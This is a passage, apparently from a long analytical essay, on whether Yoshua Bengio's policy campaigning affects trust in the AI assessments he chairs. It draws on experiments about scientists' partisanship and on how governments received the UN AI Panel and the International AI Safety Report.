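Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. Their belief that it was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and their belief that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. Biden supporters' belief that it was well informed rose by about 0.1, and their belief that it was unbiased did not clearly change.

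While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang also offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19. Among Trump supporters, the share who asked for *Nature*'s article fell from 37.1% to 22.9%. Their trust in American scientists also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, although those scientists had not endorsed anyone as a group. The endorsement did not noticeably change what either side thought of the candidates.

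An average over the whole sample would have hidden most of this. Zhang analysed the answers of 1,536 Trump supporters and 2,349 Biden supporters, so the average change in belief that *Nature* was well informed is:

(1,536 × −0.854 + 2,349 × 0.108) ÷ 3,885 ≈ −0.27

*Nature*'s loss of trust was the same size as Dr Wilson's over compulsory flu shots. But nearly all of *Nature*'s loss came from one political side, while Wilson's did not clearly depend on readers' politics. When an assessment is meant for every government, pleasing one side can't make up for losing the other's trust.

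Other researchers have since found the same pattern with more journals. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke describes three experiments with 6,281 participants, covering endorsements by five journals in 2020 and three in 2024. People who read the endorsements trusted science as an institution less and doubted its impartiality more.

### Scientists who reveal their politics

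Individual scientists also lose credibility when they show which party they favour. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed 1,704 Americans profiles of invented scientists on X, formerly Twitter. Each profile had a biography and a real post that made the scientist seem strongly or moderately Democratic, strongly or moderately Republican, or neutral. Participants rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. The table compares the partisan scientists' ratings with those of the neutral scientist.

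| Scientist's politics | All participants | Democratic participants | Republican participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | Little change | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | Little change | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Both sides punished their opponents, and punished strong views more than moderate ones. It made no difference whether the scientist was posting about their own field. Alabrese and colleagues got almost the same results from another 2,000 Americans. *Politicized scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2025), a later version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion.

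The researchers also tested 135 journalists, who matter because most people hear about scientists through the media. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. They rated Democratic scientists only 5% less credible, a difference that could be due to chance. Democratic scientists were probably penalized less because many of the journalists were liberal.

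In another test, some fictional economists shared research on a politically charged subject without showing any party loyalty. Republicans still found them less credible when the research clashed with Republican views. A panel chair who only repeats its findings could lose trust in the same way if those findings come to suit one party.

The experiment measured a loss of credibility, but the 128 scientists surveyed for the 2024 paper expected, on average, a larger one. Many of them hesitated to share political views online.

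### The difference between a policy and a party

A scientist can ask a government for licences whichever party runs it, but endorsing a candidate means backing one party. Zhang uses Donner's continuum to explain why endorsements do more harm: they go past recommending a policy to recommending how people should vote to get it. A simpler explanation may also apply, which is that a policy proposal shows listeners what a scientist thinks about one subject, while a party loyalty seems to show what she thinks about dozens, including many on which they disagree with her.

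None of the campaigns described so far in which Bengio took part involved asking people to vote for a candidate. The experiments with Dr Wilson are therefore more relevant to his situation than the one with *Nature*, and it would be a mistake to use *Nature*'s large losses of trust to estimate how much trust scientists lose by asking for AI licences.

A request can become partisan even if its wording stays the same, though. If one American party adopted AI licensing and the other opposed it, listeners would start to hear a call for licences as a sign of party loyalty. President Trump's rejection of international control of AI may already have made the subject more partisan in the United States. A campaigning scientist can avoid endorsing candidates and seek supporters in both parties, but she can't control which policies the parties fight over.

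*Science shouldn't be political* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Academic Ethics*, recommends that scientists generally avoid political involvement to protect public trust, except in rare cases where science gains more than it loses. The experiments provide good support for this advice on elections, but much less on policy proposals, because proposing a policy often doesn't reduce trust in a scientist and sometimes increases it.

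### What people want from scientists

In surveys, most people want scientists to take part in policy. Van Sebille and colleagues report that in the 2021 study, 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. They also cite a 68-country survey by Cologna and colleagues (2025), in which majorities in almost every country wanted scientists involved in policymaking.

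The wording of such questions matters a great deal, because a person could favour involvement in policymaking, which includes writing the Safety Report, and still want the report's chair to keep quiet about licences. The 2021 question is more relevant, but it was about climate scientists in general, not those leading an official assessment.

German surveys from around the start of the pandemic show that people can want science to guide politics without wanting scientists involved in it. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that 55.6% of Germans agreed that political decisions should be based on science when asked about climate change in September 2019, and 81% agreed when asked about the coronavirus in April 2020. Yet agreement that it is "not up to scientists to get involved in politics" also rose significantly when the pandemic began. Perhaps people became warier of scientists in politics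 once they saw how much influence scientists could have, although the two surveys are hard to compare because they asked about different subjects.

### Why a chair might lose more than Dr Wilson

Dr Wilson had no official duty to be neutral. An earlier experiment, described by Beall and colleagues, suggests that this could matter. The psychologists Anna Rabinovich, Thomas Morton and Megan Birney led people to believe that climate scientists mostly aim to inform or mostly aim to persuade, then gave them either an informative or a persuasive message from such scientists. The persuasive message increased trust among people who expected persuasion and reduced it among people who expected information. The informative message did the opposite. Trust seems to have depended more on whether the message matched people's expectations than on whether it was persuasive.

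People expect the chair of a "non-prescriptive" assessment to provide information. If she then calls for licences, she may lose more trust than a researcher who makes the same request but never promised to be neutral. Zhang's results are consistent with this. Among Trump supporters, trust in *Nature* fell two to three times as much in those who had thought it very unlikely that the journal had made an endorsement as in those who had been sure that it had.

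Scientists who campaign may lose less trust among people who already know their views. Bengio had signed public appeals before Britain appointed him, so officials who follow AI closely can't have been shocked when he asked for licences in 2026. They may have adjusted their trust in him years ago. A voter who first hears of him as co-chair of the UN Panel and later reads about his campaign is more likely to feel misled.

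Dr Wilson's case differs from Bengio's in other ways. Wilson was fictional, and participants knew only a few sentences about him. Bengio has had a long career, so one more speech may change few minds, but his critics also have years of statements to quote. Participants usually saw a single message and rated the speaker straight away, with no opponent to point out that he was campaigning, as someone would in a real dispute over AI policy.

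The participants also differed from the officials who read assessments. Most were members of the American public, in a country where trust in science is unusually tied to party. The officials come from many countries, and they may know more about the evidence or have a policy to defend. The 135 journalists were the only professional audience in any of these studies. No speaker in the experiments described here was an AI researcher, or led an official assessment of the subject he campaigned on, so the results only suggest what might happen to an AI scientist who does both.

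### An experiment on the dual role

A suitable experiment would vary both the scientist's job and her advocacy. Every participant would read an interview with an invented AI scientist, followed by a one-page summary of an official assessment. For half the participants, she would be the chair of the assessment, and for the other half, an equally distinguished researcher who had no part in it. She would explain what AI systems can do in every interview, and half of each group would also see her call for licences.

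Participants would then say how likely they think it is that the assessment's main finding is true. This is a better test than asking whether they like the scientist, because the worry about a campaigning chair is that people will reject the report. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Scientist's job | Belief in the finding if she only explains it | Belief if she also calls for licences | Change |
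|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher outside the assessment | 65% | 63% | −2 points |
| Chair of the assessment | 70% | 60% | −10 points |

In this example, advocacy by an outside scientist lowers trust in the report by 2 points, and advocacy by the report's chair lowers it by 10. The effect of combining the two jobs is the difference, 8 points. Experiments like the ones with Dr Wilson can fill in only the top row.

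Measuring that difference would take a lot of people, because it combines the uncertainty of four averages. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, each of the four groups needs about:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

If d is 0.2, each group needs 784 people, or about 3,100 in all. That is roughly the size of the larger studies above, so a survey of the public would be affordable. With only 400 officials, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 standard deviations or more, twice the loss of trust Dr Wilson suffered for advocating compulsory flu shots. Researchers could get more data from a small group by having each official judge several invented chairs, as Alabrese and colleagues did with their scientists.

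Several additions would help settle arguments between the two sides. In some interviews, the chair would say that she was speaking only for herself, to test whether the disclaimer that defenders rely on works. In others she would oppose licences, to test whether people mind advocacy or only advocacy they disagree with. Some participants would learn about her campaign before hearing of the assessment and others afterwards, and some would also read a politician's attack on her. Researchers would need to make these additions one or two at a time, since each one that doubles the number of groups also doubles the number of participants needed.

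They should also ask separately whether the report seems competent, honest and impartial, and let participants choose which of several reports to pass on to a minister. Zhang's offer of vaccine articles shows why a choice is useful. Declining information about a dangerous virus is a more serious response than ticking a box about trust, which people can easily do just to annoy the other side.

### Trust that people give and trust that scientists deserve

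Even that experiment would measure only how much people trust a campaigning chair, not how much they should. If belief in the finding fell by 10 points, people might be unfairly discounting good evidence, or sensibly allowing for a chair who raises too many alarms, like the committed chair in the earlier worked example. Dr Wilson's ratings can't show whether lower trust is justified either, because an invented scientist has no record of being right or wrong.

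Results that show no loss of trust have the same problem. If the public trusts a scientist as much after he calls for cuts at coal plants as it did before, his reputation is safe. But unchanged trust shows that no harm was done only if his work is as accurate as people believe.

*Nature*'s endorsement did not change its articles about vaccines, so Trump supporters who avoided them probably lost useful information. But readers who can't check the articles themselves have some reason to wonder whether editors who take sides in an election also take sides when they choose what to publish. Zhang notes that these readers may be judging the journal by whether its statements fit what they already believe, as theories of rational belief predict.

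Finding out how much trust campaigning scientists deserve would require studying their work. Reviewers who did not know who wrote each section of an assessment could compare it with the research it cites and count the claims that overstate or understate that research. If campaigners' sections contained no more exaggeration than their colleagues' sections, people would be wrong to trust them less for campaigning. Few authors campaign, so it might take several editions of the assessment to get a clear answer.

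The experiment on the dual role could also test readers' judgement by giving some of them a summary that overstates its evidence. Ideally, readers would believe the accurate summary more than the exaggerated one, whether or not the report's chair had campaigned. If her campaigning reduced belief in both by the same amount, readers would be reacting to her rather than to the quality of the report. If they believed both equally when she had never campaigned, her silence would have protected the report's reputation, but exaggeration could still mislead its readers.

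## How the AI assessments have been received

Dr Wilson never led an assessment, but Bengio has led two, and governments have had time to respond to both. His campaigning could have harmed them by leading governments, companies or other scientists to dismiss the reports, or by making the reports lean towards the policies he wants.

### The vote on the UN Panel

The General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus in August 2025, before it had members or co-chairs. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the bloc had consistently prioritized the Panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

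On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the 40 members, and the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* identifies her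 as Lauren Lovelace and quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". Her objections concern the UN's role and would apply equally to a panel whose members had never signed a petition.

Her objection to the Panel "as currently constituted" could refer to its terms or to the people on it. The United States had let the terms pass in August, even though it was willing to vote alone against a different resolution that morning. By February the Panel had members, one of whom had recently signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. But the UN's summary doesn't record her criticising any of them by name, and Bengio was not yet co-chair. Desmarais notes in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that the members also included two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer.

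Governments could object to individual members. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, who helps manage a state-owned bank. The summary records no similar complaint about Bengio.

Britain told the new members that trust in the Panel depended on its independence, rigour and integrity and on its ability to reflect diverse perspectives. Britain also urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The European Union called the Panel's independence essential to its legitimacy. China wanted the Panel to treat building poorer countries' AI capacity as a core issue, and Iran said developing countries must be heard.

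### What governments asked the co-chairs

On 19 June, 12 days before the Panel released its preliminary report, Bengio and Ressa answered governments' questions in the General Assembly. In the automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), 35 delegations speak, not including the United States. Nobody mentions Bengio's campaigns, although the earliest began more than three years before the meeting.

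Many speakers mentioned independence, but their concerns differed. France wanted the Panel to keep its distance from power and money, and urged it not to be afraid to sound the alarm. Russia expected a politically neutral text limited to non-military uses of AI. Switzerland said the Panel's credibility depended above all on the excellence, diversity and integrity of its experts, and that drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's job.

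India came closest to expressing a worry about a campaigning co-chair. It asked the Panel to follow its mandate strictly, to avoid "policy prescription", and not to let risks become the sole focus of its work. South Korea said that AI governance should be driven by evidence, not fear. These remarks could have been polite ways of suggesting that Bengio is an alarmist, but they could also have been about the AI debate in general, and both countries thanked the co-chairs for their work.

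The European Union raised the issue of employers more directly, asking in its written statement, EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), how the Panel managed possible conflicts of interest when many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa replied that members' disclosures were continuing and that the Panel strictly limited who could attend its meetings and see its documents. Britain asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology, four months after urging it to publish its procedures. The co-chairs described how the members had drafted the report but didn't say whether they would publish the methodology.

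Several governments wanted recommendations from the Panel. Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, asked which concrete recommendations it was considering on access to AI. China separately said it hoped the recommendations would be practical and actionable, and Kenya and the Philippines also looked forward to recommendations. Bengio told them that the Panel would make none. These governments wanted advice that the Panel's mandate forbids it to give, so they may not have minded that its co-chair had policy ideas of his own.

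### The United States and the Safety Report

The United States backed the 2025 edition of the Safety Report but not the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that it had commented on drafts before declining to sign the final version. The US Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision. Without a stated reason, it is impossible to say whether the government disliked the report's content, its chair or international agreements in general.

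The most obvious rival explanation is that the Trump administration would have refused whoever was in the chair. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). The United States also refused to sign the summit's declaration, which asked for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It, US Won’t Join International Treaty*. In January 2026, the month before the second edition came out, the United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, two decisions that had nothing to do with Bengio.

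The history of the two editions fits this explanation. Bengio chaired both, and the United States backed the first even though, by the time it appeared, he had signed the letter calling for a pause and supported the California bill. Most of the work on the first edition took place under President Biden, and the work on the second took place under President Trump. But Bengio also campaigned more between the two editions, signing the calls for red lines and for a ban on superintelligence, so the change of president was not the only difference.

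Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientist who is wary of licensing, suggested a less direct way campaigning could have done harm. Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* quotes an interview from soon after the Paris summit, in which he said that Vance was partly pushing back against the idea that making AI safer means shutting it down. Kapoor thought the debate had shifted drastically from evidence to speculation about existential risk. He also warned that if governments disavowed safety, companies would take ever greater risks.

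If he is right, campaigns like the one for a pause made AI safety look suspect to the Trump administration, which hurt the reception of a report with "safety" in its title. A rule barring chairs from campaigning would not have prevented this, because the pause letter came out before Bengio became chair, and thousands of people who had no part in any assessment signed it too.

### Sorting the objections

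The table groups the main objections to the two assessments by their grounds.

| Ground | Objection | Was it about Bengio? |
|---|---|---|
| The UN's authority | The United States said that AI governance was not the UN's business | No |
| Selection of members | Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated | No |
| Industry ties | The European Union asked about members' links with technology companies, and Oweke doubted the Panel's independence from them | No |
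| Funding | Ahmed reported ties between the Panel and donors who had financed AI companies | No |
| Overlapping roles | Kahl asked how institutions had checked Bengio's contracts and grants | Yes, but about his interests and not his campaigns |
| Content | Ireland's representative found the interim Safety Report too negative, and Tucker and colleagues thought the UN Panel emphasised catastrophic risk too much | Partly, since he controlled the Safety Report's tone and is one of the UN Panel's most prominent members |
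| The chair's advocacy | Salvaggio linked the UN Panel's definition of AI to Bengio's warnings about existential risk | Yes |

No government or company appears in the last row. Governments that dislike international regulation of AI have had little reason to attack the co-chair, because they could make the better argument that the UN shouldn't be involved at all. Michael Kratsios made much the same argument at the Security Council in September.

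Salvaggio, the one critic who brings up Bengio's advocacy, wants companies to take more responsibility for AI and complains that Bengio's warnings help them. He argues that warnings of existential risk work as free advertising because they make the companies' products sound powerful. On this view, Bengio's campaigning biases the Panel in the industry's favour, although Bengio has asked governments to license the industry and make it buy insurance. Salvaggio is not worried that the advocacy gives opponents of regulation an excuse to ignore the findings.

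### Who has used the reports

People who advise on or make policy have read both assessments. The California report on frontier AI quotes the 2025 Safety Report's account of the evidence dilemma at length. All 193 UN member states were invited to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, which Brookings describes as informed by the UN Panel's first report. The General Assembly had required the Panel to present its work there, which weakens this as evidence of influence.

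The UN Panel has used the Safety Report. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the report was a very significant source and that the Panel had relied on its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. This was sensible, since the Panel had only a few months to write, but it means that the two assessments don't independently confirm each other. If Bengio's opinions biased the Safety Report, the Panel's report could have inherited that bias. A minister who finds the same warning in both should give the Panel's report less weight than one written from scratch.

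The law-firm blog Inside Privacy and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily both noted that the 2026 edition of the Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. China Daily also quoted Clare, who wrote the report with Bengio, as saying that policymakers should try to understand the situation better, whatever their position on policy. Readers of either article would have had little reason to mistake the report for one of Bengio's campaigns.

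A newspaper has even used the UN Panel as an authority against alarm. After the Panel's members spoke in New York in September, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* published 陈 (2026), *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* ("UN experts refute AI 'doomsday' claims"). The article quotes Bengio alongside Barral and Ressa, and ends with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, putting the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%. Bengio had asked people to separate what scientists know from what they extrapolate, but he had not refuted anything. The newspaper used him to argue against alarm despite his reputation as a campaigner.

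These examples show that people read and cited the assessments. They don't show that any government changed its policy because of them.

### The Safety Report beside its chair's opinions

If Bengio's opinions had shaped the Safety Report, it might overstate the evidence on the subjects he campaigns about. The table compares the 2026 edition with what he has said or signed on four of these subjects.

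| Subject | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Models increasingly behave differently in tests, which makes their risks harder to estimate | The dangers of AI are "real and imminent", and even a 1% chance of disaster is unacceptable |
| Timelines | Trends are consistent with continued progress until 2030, but nothing guarantees it, and progress could also speed up | Progress could stall or continue exponentially |
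| Licensing | No recommendation; describes combining tests before release, monitoring afterwards and tracking incidents | Frontier AI "should be licensed like other critical technologies" |
| Slowing development | No recommendation; acting early on weak evidence could be "ineffective or even harmful" | Signed calls for a six-month pause and for a prohibition on superintelligence |

Bengio's public statements on timelines hardly differ from the report. Both express uncertainty, and he told the General Assembly in June that "no one has a crystal ball". On loss of control, his evidence is similar to the report's, but he adds a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. His statements differ most from the report on licensing and slowing development, where its mandate prevents it from taking a side. This is what one would expect if he were keeping his assessment work separate from his campaigning.

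The change in the report's description of the evidence dilemma also counts in Bengio's favour. The 2026 wording makes the case for early action look weaker than the 2025 wording did, although he signed two more appeals for governments to act between the two editions. If his campaigning had influenced the wording, the case would probably have looked stronger.

A table like this can't show the report's overall tone, which was what Ireland's representative objected to in the interim edition. The comparison also depends on the statements chosen. The differences would be smaller with Bengio's most careful remarks and larger with the slogans of the appeals he signed.

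### The UN Panel's report and its launch

The UN Panel's preliminary report gives less space than Bengio wanted to one of his concerns, AI systems that improve themselves. When Russia asked about such systems in June, he said that the report raised the question "very briefly" and that it deserved more. The Panel was short of time, so this doesn't prove that his colleagues overruled him. But if Bengio had been using his position as co-chair to impose his own agenda, he would presumably have found room for it.

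Most of the delegations had asked about development, inequality and access to AI, but Bengio used his last two turns to discuss autonomous agents, self-improvement and cyberattacks, and mostly left languages, education and children's safety to Ressa. Some delegations had asked about the technical topics, and it made sense for the computer scientist to take those questions. Still, anyone who only heard Bengio speak would have thought the report was more about control than it is.

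When Poland and Latvia asked which risks governments were underestimating, he was careful to say that his answer was his own opinion. He thought people paid too little attention to how far the technology might advance. He later described much the same dilemma as the Safety Report does, but added that the stakes should guide governments' decisions. That principle supports precaution whenever the possible harm is very large, which is close to his argument about a 1% chance of disaster.

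The speakers at the launch in July used more alarming language than the report. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, listed the report's findings, which included enormous potential benefits, uneven adoption, poor coverage of most of the world's languages, and a shortage of methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes a statement released with the report, in which Bengio stressed deceptive behaviour and catastrophic harm. Ressa told reporters that AI was advancing as fast as ever, that a few were gaining more of the power, and that "control is not guaranteed", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

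The UN secretary-general, Guterres, went further than either of them. He told governments "Do not wait", The National reported, and urged them not to delay common rules for AI. He is not a scientist and the ban on recommendations doesn't apply to him, but he had nominated the Panel's members. A government could have suspected the Panel of being part of a push for regulation from his remarks alone, without knowing about Bengio's campaigns.

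### What sceptical contributors say

People who disagree with Bengio about policy have helped to write the Safety Report. In the 2025 edition, Kapoor led a section on open models, which anyone can download and modify, and his colleague Arvind Narayanan also contributed. Kapoor argued that people should judge such models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond what existing technology makes possible.

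Kapoor gave the example of a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed a chatbot could help someone trying to make a biological weapon. All the information was also on Wikipedia, so he thought the exercise was little evidence of any extra danger from the chatbot. Such reasoning usually weakens the case for restricting AI, yet it appeared in a report over which Bengio had the final say.

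Kapoor said the report was valuable because it showed agreement among experts with "wildly different opinions", and that even setting out their disagreements was helpful. He opposes the kind of licensing Bengio wants, so his praise is better evidence of balance than an ally's would be. It is still limited evidence, because he was talking to his own university's website about a project he had worked on, and leading one section gave him no control over the summary. He is listed as a contributor to the 2026 edition too, so he was at least willing to take part again.

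Bengio told the General Assembly that each member of the UN Panel could read the whole report at the end and either sign off on it or have their disagreement printed. No member could veto the majority's view, and none asked for a printed dissent. Ressa added that members could challenge any wording during the process.

Since the members include several company employees, the lack of dissent suggests that the text reflected more than Bengio's own views. The authors may also have already removed whatever the sceptics would have objected to. Ressa told governments that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who have to agree end up near the centre. If so, the report may understate what many of its authors believe. But if most of them were already worried about AI, the centre of the group could still be more worried than the centre of the field.

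### What polite silence can hide

Diplomats who distrust a speaker rarely tell him so in front of colleagues. Suppose that seven of the 35 delegations in June privately trusted the Panel less because of Bengio's campaigns, and that each had a 5% chance of mentioning it. (Both numbers are invented.) The chance that none of them would do so is:

0.95⁷ ≈ 70%

If each had a 30% chance of speaking up, the chance of silence would be only 8%. The first figure is probably closer to how diplomats behave, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody minded. An official can also quietly discount a report at home by leaving it out of a briefing or asking another adviser.

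Bengio's fame makes the effect of his campaigning even harder to isolate. Some officials and journalists pay attention to the assessments because he leads them, and he is well known outside computer science partly because of his warnings. His campaigning could therefore have put off some readers and attracted others. The reports would also have drawn very few objections if nobody had heard of them.

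No comparable assessment has a chair who stays out of the policy debate. The Safety Report may eventually provide one, since Bengio's last documented term as its chair ended in March 2026. If a chair who doesn't campaign leads the next edition and the Trump administration still refuses to back it, the rival explanation will look stronger. If the administration does back it, Bengio's critics will have their best evidence so far, provided his departure is the main thing that has changed.
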